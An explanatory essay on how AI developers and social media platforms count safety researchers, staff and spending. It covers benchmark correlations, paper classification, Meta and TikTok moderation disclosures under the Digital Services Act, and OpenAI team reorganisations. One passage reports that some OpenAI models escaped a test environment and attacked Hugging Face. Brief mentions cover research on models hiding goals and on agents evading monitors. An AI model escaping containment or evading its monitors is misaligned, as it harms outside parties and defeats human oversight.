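The correlations can't show how much developers spent, because the data contained no budgets or staff numbers. A developer might have paid a large team to improve truthfulness even though more compute would have had much the same effect. Better resistance to jailbreaks probably comes from something other than general ability, but achieving it could have taken a small team or a large one.

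### Objections and later tests

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* summarises the paper, and a reader there raised a serious problem. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the correlations may describe the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by including more models with heavy safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not prove causation and might change with other models. The correlations still offer a reasonable first guess about which problems will shrink as models improve.

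A follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), suggests that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends heavily on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. For the first nine models, the share of harmless records correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. With 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. The correlation for balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for spotting unsafe records, was 0.71. The same benchmark can therefore look like a capability test or not, depending on which of its scores a developer reports.

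R-Judge's headline score also rewards a model that makes no judgement. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so small differences between models mean little, but this flaw comes from the scoring formula and doesn't depend on those runs.

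Two other papers from 2026 separate safety from capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that GPT-5 might rate as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of failures in AI agents, finds that safety and capability improve only partly together. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would predict, which is some evidence that dedicated safety work can achieve what a bigger model would not.

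### Counting papers by their titles

Publication counts also depend on the boundary between safety and capability research. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke's count from January 2026, covers OpenAI posts from 2016 onward, Anthropic posts from 2021 and Google DeepMind papers from 2023. Finke used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a smooth curve for each company.

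The results appear as curves, with no percentages in the text. They show a rise for OpenAI, a fall for Anthropic and a slight rise for Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, and that a new comparison might rank it level with OpenAI. However, the ranking is weakly supported because the uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap.

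Finke also doubted the method because it treats every item as equal, although OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and Google DeepMind's list consists of papers. Another doubt was that Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while its product teams started to publish more.

Rounding makes the result sensitive to wording. If the model gives a title a 49 percent probability of being about safety, the post counts for nothing, while at 51 percent it counts in full. If new titles moved nine of Anthropic's 86 posts across that line, its overall safety share would change by about 10 percentage points. Moving six of OpenAI's 59 posts would have the same effect on OpenAI's share. A developer could retitle posts this way, for example by changing "reliable agents" to "safe agents", without changing any research, though nobody has shown that one has. Honest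 titles can also mislead a classifier. "Activation Oracles" and "Putting up Bumpers", from Anthropic's separate alignment blog, give little hint of their subject.

Reading abstracts as well as titles helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent.

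Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, but "explainable AI", which has the same aim of explaining what models do, was in a separate category outside safety. Without interpretability and alignment training, the safety total would fall to 1,214 papers, or 2.2 percent. An organisation's count also depends on how papers are assigned to it. Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers if its researchers must have led the work, and 107 if any affiliated author is enough.

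### Would the developer have done it anyway?

A project's topic does not establish its purpose, so critics can apply an additionality test, which counts safety work only if the developer would not have done it for commercial reasons alone.

Suppose 50 of the example developer's 120 safety researchers work on human feedback, 30 on robustness, 25 on interpretability and 15 on whether models pursue hidden goals. If the product groups would have paid for 45, 20, 5 and 0 of these positions respectively, 70 of the researchers would be doing the same work anyway. The additional effort would be the other 50 people, or 5 percent of all researchers instead of the published 12 percent.

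The line is hard to draw because nobody can observe what would have happened without a given piece of research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defends having worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, though he says progress in RLHF is not automatically progress in alignment. He argues that RLHF did little for profits at that stage and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. A commenter replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano guessed in reply that progress towards human-level AI would have been only one to four weeks slower without ChatGPT's release. People who knew the technology well disagreed about the commercial importance of RLHF even after ChatGPT came out.

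The same discussion produced a good argument against a strict yes-or-no test. A critic said that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, developing it for safety made no difference. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". If concern for safety brings a method forward by two years, those two years are additional even though the method would have arrived eventually.

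A broader reply is that useful safety work should count even when it is profitable. Passengers have no reason to discount an airline's engine maintenance because the airline does it to avoid losing business. In Tsoy's model, too, commercial rewards lead to real safety investment. This reply is right if the figure is meant to measure how much work goes into making a system safe. It is less convincing when a developer offers the figure as proof of its commitment, because profitable work is weak evidence of what the company would do when safety and profit conflict.

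Outsiders can roughly gauge additionality by looking for research with little commercial appeal. Delaney and colleagues identified three such areas: deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, preventing harmful interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start. Together, these areas accounted for three of the 80 papers. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* considers which research outside funders should support, given what companies would do anyway, and mentions ambitious alignment projects and ways to verify treaties.

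Three papers out of 80 is suggestive, but it does not mean that only 4 percent of developers' safety work was additional. Some of the other 77 papers may have gone beyond what the market would reward, and the count excludes unpublished work. The researchers also left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis, and these might lead a company to do more safety work than commercial incentives alone would.

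Incentives can also change quickly. The study found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, and a reader commenting on *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies* noted that companies seemed to have little reason to pursue the topic. By August 2026, OpenAI had a monitoring system and was willing to spend extra compute on it. A company that deploys powerful agents may now need such controls to protect its own business, so research that looked additional in 2024 might not be additional today.

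## How can moderation, security and product work be counted as safety?

Many of the people who make an AI developer's products safer do no research. Moderators close fraudsters' accounts, and security engineers stop thieves from copying a model. A company can truthfully count these people as safety staff, but the total can be several times the number of its safety researchers.

### What the neighbouring jobs prevent

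Trust and safety staff enforce the rules for using a product. At an AI developer, they might look for customers who generate scam messages or sexual images of children, suspend their accounts and report serious cases to the police. Security staff protect the company's systems. A thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could run it without the developer's safeguards, so good security protects the public as well as the company's investment.

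Privacy staff stop users' conversations from leaking. Reliability engineers keep the service running, which matters a lot if a hospital depends on it. Compliance lawyers check that products obey the law, while policy staff talk to governments and write rules for what a model may do. Policy work is the hardest to classify, because the same person might help a legislature draft one safety law and argue against another.

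Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, defines 14 dimensions of "responsible AI" and lists safety, security, privacy and reliability separately, but the entries overlap. Protection against misuse comes under security, although the Future of Life Institute's paper count treats research on misuse as safety. The report's example of safety is an industrial control system that has gone through penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. At most companies, the security team would do that work.

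The dimensions can also conflict. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training to improve one dimension consistently made others worse. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness. People counted in the same total may therefore be partly undoing each other's work.

### From 3 to 16 percent without a new hire

The table starts with the 120 full-time safety researchers among the example developer's 4,000 staff, then adds four other groups to the safety total one at a time.

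| Group added | People | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers | 120 | 120 | 3% |
| Trust and safety | 200 | 320 | 8% |
| Security | 180 | 500 | 12.5% |
| People who train models to behave well | 100 | 600 | 15% |
| Policy | 40 | 640 | 16% |

The developer can report any of these percentages without changing anyone's job. Even among researchers, the 100 people who train models to behave well are a borderline case, because their methods improve both the product and its safety.

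A broad total can also hide a fall in one of its parts. If the developer cuts its safety researchers from 120 to 60 the following year and hires 80 moderators, its safety total still rises from 640 to 660. Moderation also tends to grow with the number of users, so a developer that doubles its users may need many more moderators just to protect each user as well as before.

Whether the 16 percent is misleading depends largely on what the company has said before. If it reported 3 percent last year and now presents 16 percent as growth, it is relabeling. If it has always reported 16 percent and listed the five groups, it is openly using a wide definition, and readers can work out the narrow figure themselves.

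### Why a company might count everyone

There is a good case for the wide definition. Researchers may discover that a model can help with cyberattacks, but somebody has to block the requests to prevent any. Moderators also see how people actually misuse a product, while researchers may only be guessing. The trust and safety team is the part of the company that matters to a teenager whom a stranger is blackmailing with fake images.

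A narrow definition can also penalise a developer for organising its safety work well. Facebook said in *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) that it used to fix safety problems after specific abuses had occurred, but now places safety and security teams inside its product teams to deal with problems during development. If the example developer moved 30 of its 120 safety researchers into product teams, a count of its central safety group would show a 25 percent cut, even though its products might well be safer.

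The five groups are still not interchangeable. Two hundred moderators cannot find out whether a model hides its goals, and 120 alignment researchers would probably be bad at moderation. Customers and legislators would therefore learn more from a list of the five groups than from the total of 640.

### Forty thousand people at Meta, and at TikTok

Social media companies were publishing broad safety totals well before AI developers faced questions about theirs. Facebook, now called Meta, said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that its "safety and security" teams would double that year to 20,000 people, including 7,500 content reviewers. By December 2018 the total was over 30,000. About half were reviewers, who were a mix of employees, contractors and staff of partner companies.

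The BBC's *Who's policing Facebook?* found that an earlier total of 15,000 included engineers, data analysts and people in many related jobs as well as reviewers. Most of the reviewers worked for outside firms such as Accenture, though Facebook would not say exactly how many.

In September 2021 Facebook said that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $13 billion in this work since 2016. It published these figures in reply to critics who, in its view, were leaving out important context. Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported "40,000 employees", although a company spokesman said the number included outside contractors. Calling them all employees is an easy mistake, and it makes the company's own workforce look more committed to safety than the figure can show.

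Meta said in January 2022 that its partners employed over 15,000 reviewers, and that its own full-time employees who review content also have other duties. Subtracting the partners' reviewers from the 40,000 leaves up to 25,000 people, some of whom may spend only part of their time on safety.

Spending is harder to trace than headcount. Meta's *Preventing election interference* page gives a figure of $20 billion since 2016, citing a company report from 2023. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada told a parliamentary committee that the company had invested "more than $50 billion" since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). If both numbers are right and use the same definition, Meta spent more in the year or two between them than in the seven years before. It seems more likely that the official misspoke or used a wider definition, but outsiders cannot tell.

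Even without such jumps, a running total "since 2016" is a flattering way to present spending because it can never fall. If Meta halved its safety budget, the total would still rise every year.

TikTok has reported the same number of people. TikTok (2022) announced that it was merging its remaining US safety team with its global trust and safety team, for a combined total of over 40,000 "safety professionals". TikTok's *Digital Services Act update* (2023) began by citing 40,000 people who work to keep users safe. In written answers to the US Senate in January 2024, TikTok (2024) again put the number at more than 40,000 and said it expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year.

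In the same answers, TikTok declined to give its revenue, so senators could not work out what share of it went to safety. Dividing the safety spending by the 40,000 people gives about $50,000 each, even if nothing went on software or offices. That would be very low pay for an engineer in California, which suggests that a large part of them are moderators in places where wages are lower.

### What the European breakdown revealed

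The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report how many people moderate content for them, broken down by the EU's 24 official languages. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) takes this to include contractors as well as employees. The first reports were due by 6 November 2023.

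Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the size of the safety and security team as "around 40,000" and, nearby, lists reviewers for official EU languages on Facebook and Instagram who add up to 7,932. The headline figure covers the whole world and many jobs besides reviewing, so the gap does not mean that Meta inflated it. However, a European who read only the headline figure could not have guessed how many reviewers worked in EU languages.

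The table shows large differences between the languages. The last column is the share of Facebook's automatic actions against posts, such as removals, that the company later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main EU countries | Reviewers per million of those users | Automatic actions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 7.8 million (Portugal) | 276 | 16.5% |
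| Spanish | 3,045 | 27.1 million (Spain) | 112 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany, Austria) | 17 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million (Italy) | 9 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million (Poland) | 6 | 9.7% |
| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million (Malta) | Not calculable | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | Not comparable | None | 6.3% |

Portugal is unlikely to need 30 times as many reviewers per user as Italy. Meta explains that its Spanish and Portuguese teams provide global coverage, so many of these people presumably review posts from Latin America. This is less clear from a note under the figures, where Meta says it has additional reviewers for reports in those languages from outside the EU. Spanish and Portuguese account for 5,199 of the 7,932 reviewers, leaving 2,733 others, so the EU total depends mostly on how Meta divides up two global teams.

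That smaller number leaves out some of the reviewers who protect Europeans. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handle material that needs no language skills, such as nudity, including in European posts.

The reversal rate in the last column is a crude outcome measure, and it does not correspond to the number of reviewers. Irish has no reviewers and a reversal rate of 6.3 percent, whereas Spanish has over 3,000 reviewers and a rate of 20.6 percent. The higher rate doesn't show that reviewers are useless, because a larger team may catch more of the software's mistakes. Meta also warns that some errors are never reversed.

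Other platforms' first reports were patchier. X reported 2,294 moderators worldwide and the same number of English speakers. DFRLab found that X listed people who knew Arabic and Hebrew but none who knew Greek or Swedish. LinkedIn covered 11 official languages but left out English. Snapchat listed staff under "language support" without explaining what they did. Google warned readers not to add up its figures, because the total might not match the number of individual people.

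TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, about a sixth of its headline worldwide figure. According to Euronews (2024), none of them worked specifically in Maltese or Irish, although TikTok said its language skills covered "at least one official language" of every member state. Both statements can be true, since English is an official language in Malta and Ireland. TikTok's careful wording made the coverage sound more complete than it was, and a journalist could spot the gap because the company had published a breakdown by language. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, compared later reports from four companies and also found that few moderators covered the smaller languages.

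### What remained unclear

The DSA gave outsiders better figures but didn't settle what they meant. The EU introduced a common template for the reports from July 2025, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first results from eight platforms. A moderator who speaks three languages can appear three times in the figures. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than its total number of moderators. YouTube listed 6,024 people who work in no particular language and did not explain their role.

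Meta's English figures show how much a change of definition can alter a headcount. Its report for the first half of 2025 lists 310 English reviewers. On the new template, it reported all of its moderators as proficient in English, with 4 percent working only in English. Social Media Today, a trade publication, puts the EU total in Meta's March 2026 report at about 7,700, and 4 percent of that is 308. Meta apparently kept almost the same number of English specialists while its count of English speakers rose about 25-fold.

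This documented change of category is a poor example of gaming, because it came with a new official template and Meta disclosed the 4 percent figure that lets readers adjust for it. Still, someone who compared only the two English totals would have concluded that Meta had hired thousands of people.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database to which the DSA requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision. The two should agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its rules. Facebook's figures were close, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database. LinkedIn reported 4 million actions but filed records for only 150,000, and X reported 21 million and filed none.

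The researchers rated X's reports among the best of the eight and its database records the worst, so they suspect that different teams prepare the two sets of figures. A reader with only the report would have thought well of X's disclosure. Nobody has such a second source for an AI developer's safety staff.

Regular breakdowns also make cuts visible. TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators by the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports, 41 percent fewer than in 2024. Meta's EU count fell from about 7,700 in its March report to about 5,900 in the next one. Some of these cuts may reflect automation rather than neglect, since TikTok said that 94.1 percent of its removals in the first half of 2026 involved no human review. Meta's worldwide headline figure was 40,000 in both 2021 and 2025, but a number that round could hide large changes.

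The law does not forbid such cuts. When a member of the European Parliament asked about changes at TikTok, Virkkunen (2025) replied in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the DSA sets no specific rules on moderation resources. Platforms must enforce their rules diligently, but they choose how many people to use.

### How AI developers use the word

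Frontier developers use "safety" about as broadly as the social media companies did, but they have published fewer figures on it. The mix of stories under OpenAI's safety news shows this breadth. OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams under Mia Glaese could have changed who counts as "safety" staff, but a change of leader is not evidence that it did.

Google and Microsoft publish reports on "responsible AI", which is an even broader category. Under Stanford HAI's definitions, it includes environmental sustainability, so a responsible AI headcount could include someone who measures a data centre's water use. That would be a reasonable use of the term, but it would be misleading if a journalist or the company later relabelled "responsible AI staff" as "safety staff".

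Anthropic at least keeps its large social and economic grants separate from safety, whereas Meta's categories are easy to confuse. Meta repeated its total of 40,000 people in August 2025 but still gives no number for AI safety. A reader who wants to know how seriously Meta takes the risks of advanced AI could easily mistake the 40,000 figure for an answer.

Several other AI developers have close ties to platforms that must report under the DSA. Google owns YouTube, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and X belongs to the same group as xAI. Because of European law, Meta has disclosed that it has three Estonian-speaking reviewers, but none of these companies has published how many of its people study whether a model might deceive its makers.

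Proving that a developer had relabeled existing staff as safety staff would require two headcount totals from the same company and evidence that the definition changed between them. None of the five frontier developers gave the Future of Life Institute even one total, so relabeling at these companies is possible but not documented. The closest case involves compute rather than staff. OpenAI promised to give safety a fifth of its compute and later interpreted that promise more broadly.

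The same caution applies to figures for business as a whole. Stanford HAI reports that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17 percent in 2025. Some of those roles probably went to new hires, but others may be new titles for compliance staff who already did much the same work, and a count of roles doesn't distinguish the two.

Companies may also be disclosing less of what would help outsiders spot a changed definition. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps concern training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release, so the index offers little direct evidence about staff. But a company that has stopped publishing details of its computing resources seems unlikely to publish a breakdown of its safety team.

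## What do staff counts and hiring announcements show?

Even a company that has settled who counts as safety staff can make its effort look larger by announcing openings rather than hires. An opening is a job the company wants to fill, an offer is a job proposed to one candidate, and a hire is a candidate who accepts and starts work. The team's net growth is hires minus departures, and its share of the company also depends on how fast everyone else is hiring.

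### Sixty openings and a smaller team

Suppose the example developer announces 60 safety openings in January. It makes 52 offers, and 40 people accept and start. That year, 50 of its safety researchers leave, so the team shrinks from 120 to 110. Meanwhile, the company grows from 4,000 to 5,500 staff.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openings compared with the original team | 60 ÷ 120 | 50% |
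| Hires compared with the original team | 40 ÷ 120 | 33% |
| Net change in the team | (40 − 50) ÷ 120 | −8% |
| Share of all staff | 120 ÷ 4,000, then 110 ÷ 5,500 | 3%, then 2% |

The company could truthfully advertise either of the first two figures. To keep its safety share at 3 percent, it would have had to hire 95 safety researchers instead of 40, for a total of 165 by the end of the year.

Readers can also misread the fall from 3 to 2 percent. If the 1,500 extra staff all work in sales and the company still has 1,000 researchers, safety's share of research staff has slipped only from 12 to 11 percent. If the number of researchers grew in proportion to the company, to 1,375, that share has dropped to 8 percent.

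Companies seldom announce departures, so outsiders often hear about them from people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that only about 16 were left. Kokotajlo was well placed to know, but his allegation is ambiguous. If he meant that 16 of the original 30 remained, the figure leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired since.

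Lists of prominent departures also can't show whether safety teams grew or shrank. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who had recently left OpenAI's safety, alignment and ethics work, including Sandhini Agarwal, who used to lead safety teams there. Losing four experienced people may matter a great deal, whether or not the teams shrank.

### Olson's estimate and its rivals

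In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of how many people the leading developers employ on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that these employees might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and said investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

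The numbers usually attached to the column come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary. It credits Olson with counting about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The percentage is calculated correctly, but the counts are hard to check because, according to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and nobody has defined a "safety" role. Mentat also lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, without giving a source for either number. If the 373 includes both groups, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them.

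The figure for OpenAI has better support than the others. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial, Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety. He included the safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy teams, and others that carry out investigations. OpenAI had left the number out of its answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey, so his testimony is probably the nearest thing to an official count.

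An outside count in September 2025 produced much lower numbers, but it covered only people working full time on technical safety research. Its compiler estimated team sizes partly from research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that this method could miss many people who work on safety some of the time.

| Count | Whom it covers | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Fortune, August 2024 | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 16, down from about 30 |
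| Outside count, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind |
| Olson's estimate, according to Mentat, March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four developers, roles undefined | About 373 |
| Kolter's testimony, 2026 | Several kinds of safety team at OpenAI | About 200 |

Most of the difference between the 15 and the 200 surely comes from different definitions of safety staff, because Kolter's total includes guardrails, policy and investigations as well as research. Plotting both figures on one graph would make it look as if OpenAI's safety staff had grown thirteenfold in about a year.

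Olson's general point holds despite the doubts about her numbers. Even if the count missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be below 7 percent. But "rounding error" is harsher than the evidence supports, because the 11,000 staff include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If a quarter of a company's staff are researchers, as at the example developer, safety staff who make up 3.4 percent of all staff could be nearly 14 percent of the researchers.

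The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about the column, reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year. With 200 safety staff, their share of the workforce would fall from just under 5 percent to 2.5 percent unless the company also hired almost 200 more.

### What vacancies reveal

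Careers pages are public, so they are easy to use as evidence. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the leading developers' listings in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had grown from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

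These percentages describe the staff the companies wanted to add, not the staff they had. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings overall and about 50 in research. Those 50 could have led to a dozen new researchers or a few hundred.

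The study has no category for safety, and safety jobs can also appear under engineering, security or policy, so the 7 percent is not an upper limit on OpenAI's safety hiring. When sales takes a larger share of the openings, the other categories' combined share falls, even if the company advertises as many of those jobs as before.

Job listings are better at revealing a new kind of work. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was building a portable device from its job advertisements, including one for a camera software engineer. Similarly, an advertisement for someone to test whether AI agents can evade their monitors would be decent evidence that a company plans to study the problem, possibly well before it publishes anything.

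Staff counts and job listings show little of the work that a company hands to others. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, while its competitors had no dedicated openings, mostly because they outsource such work or keep the hiring less visible. Google DeepMind's listings reveal little about sales because Google's sales staff handle DeepMind's products. A developer that buys safety testing from outside firms, or relies on a parent company's security staff, would likewise look less active than it is.

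Vacancies are also easy to publish. A developer could advertise one safety job separately in five cities, or leave a listing up all year with no budget to fill it. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer has done either. Epoch AI's daily archive of postings would help outsiders spot listings that never close. It would help less with listings that disappear, because a company takes down a listing whether it has filled the job or cancelled it.

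### The head of preparedness

OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether its models could cause severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In late December 2025 the company advertised a job leading this work at $555,000 a year plus equity. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that it would be "a stressful job".

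OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing was for a replacement. The company had moved an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to a role related to AI reasoning in 2024, and his successor had also stepped down. The listing described a head who would "lead a small, high-impact team" and coordinate with people elsewhere in the company, but it gave little detail about the resources for the post. A large salary for one person is newsworthy, but it doesn't indicate whether that person has five researchers or fifty.

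The company did fill the job. Altman announced the appointment in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro had worked on safety at Anthropic, so the two companies' combined safety staff stayed the same size until Anthropic found a replacement.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after some of its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate risks and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI then told her publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks,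 and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's article now includes this denial and an admission that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Critics worry that no single team now sees all of the risks together. Their concern is about how the work is organised, which could change without any change in the number of staff.

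The opening and the hire were both real, but a reader in February could not have learned from either how many people would be doing preparedness work in August. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times report does not give a number either.

### The seven people on Mission Alignment

The dissolution of a team can be just as hard to interpret as a hiring announcement. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team and transferred its seven employees to other teams. The leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

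Press accounts differed on what the team had done, which leaves it unclear whether this was a cut in safety staff. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, presents the team as working on safe and trustworthy AI. However, the job advertisement it cites as support was for OpenAI's Alignment team, a different group that Kolter still listed among the company's safety teams when he testified. Ftrain quotes another version of the article's opening, which says the team's purpose was to communicate the company's mission to the public and its own employees. Data Phoenix says the team explained the mission and also checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with it.

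The similar names probably caused some of the confusion. If Mission Alignment mainly did communications, closing it took nobody away from safety research. If all seven members did safety work and then stopped, OpenAI lost about 3.5 percent of the 200 people Kolter counted.

OpenAI said the staff continued to do similar alignment work, according to *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article criticizes Achiam's new post as nominal and removed from front-line product safety. Achiam described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI. In July he announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month, and said there was no specific reason. At least one of the seven people whom OpenAI had "transferred" was therefore gone within six months, though OpenAI's original statement was accurate in February.

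### Moved to another team, but doing what?

OpenAI has given much the same explanation for several changes to its safety teams. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to two earlier groups, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. When OpenAI put its safety teams under its new head of research and safety in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development". Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes him as adding that this would give safety an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions.

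The explanation is plausible, and Facebook gave a similar one for placing safety staff in its product teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives the critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

A headcount doesn't show whether moving safety staff into product teams makes a company more or less safe. Suppose the example developer moves 30 of its 110 safety researchers into product teams, and over the following months half of their time shifts to ordinary product work. The developer can truthfully say that it has cut nobody, and it may still report 110 safety researchers, but they now do the safety work of 95. If the 30 instead keep working on safety and persuade the product teams to change several launches, the same transfer has made the company safer. Outsiders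 would need to know what the 30 were working on six months later, because a statement made on the day of the transfer can only describe the company's intentions.

### People who count for less than one

So far, the example has assumed that everybody is a full-time employee. Suppose the developer also has help from researchers who spend one day a week on safety, contractors who work half time, and fellows, who are visiting researchers on six-month placements. A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one full-time person does in a year.

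| Group | People | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers | 110 | 110 |
| Researchers who give one day a week | 100 | 20 |
| Half-time contractors | 30 | 15 |
| Fellows on six-month placements | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 260 | 155 |

The company could claim that 260 people "contribute to safety", which is 4.7 percent of its 5,500 staff. Measured in full-time equivalents, the share is 2.8 percent of staff. Even that is slightly too high, because the safety total includes contractors and fellows, while the 5,500 does not.

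Counting only full-time researchers would also be wrong, because an engineer who spends every Friday looking for ways around a model's safeguards is doing safety work. The Future of Life Institute's rule of counting each person once, by primary team, would leave out all 100 part-time researchers.

OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers to do independent work at the company. A developer with such a program could count each fellow twice, once as its own safety staff and again as support for outside research. Supervising fellows also takes up some of the full-time researchers' hours.

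The date of the count matters when hires and departures are spread unevenly over the year. If the example developer's 40 hires all start between January and June, and the 50 departures all come between July and December, the team peaks at 160 in the middle of the year. The company has perhaps 4,750 staff by then, so its safety share is 3.4 percent. A count in June therefore shows a rise from 3 percent, while a count in December shows a fall to 2 percent. A company could honestly use either date, but one that counted in December one year and in June the next would need to explain the change. An average of twelve monthly counts, here a little under 140 people, would avoid the problem.

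### When AI agents do part of the research

All of these figures are based on the assumption that people do the research, which is becoming less true. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday across its whole research organisation as of mid-August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, and it reported good progress towards that.

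The average number of AI agents per researcher across a company doesn't show how much of the agents' work goes to safety. If the example developer's 110 safety researchers each had 3.1 agents working alongside them, the team would do 451 workdays of work per day. If the company reserved most of its agents for capability research and gave the safety team only half an agent per person, the total would be 165, although the headcount would still be 110.

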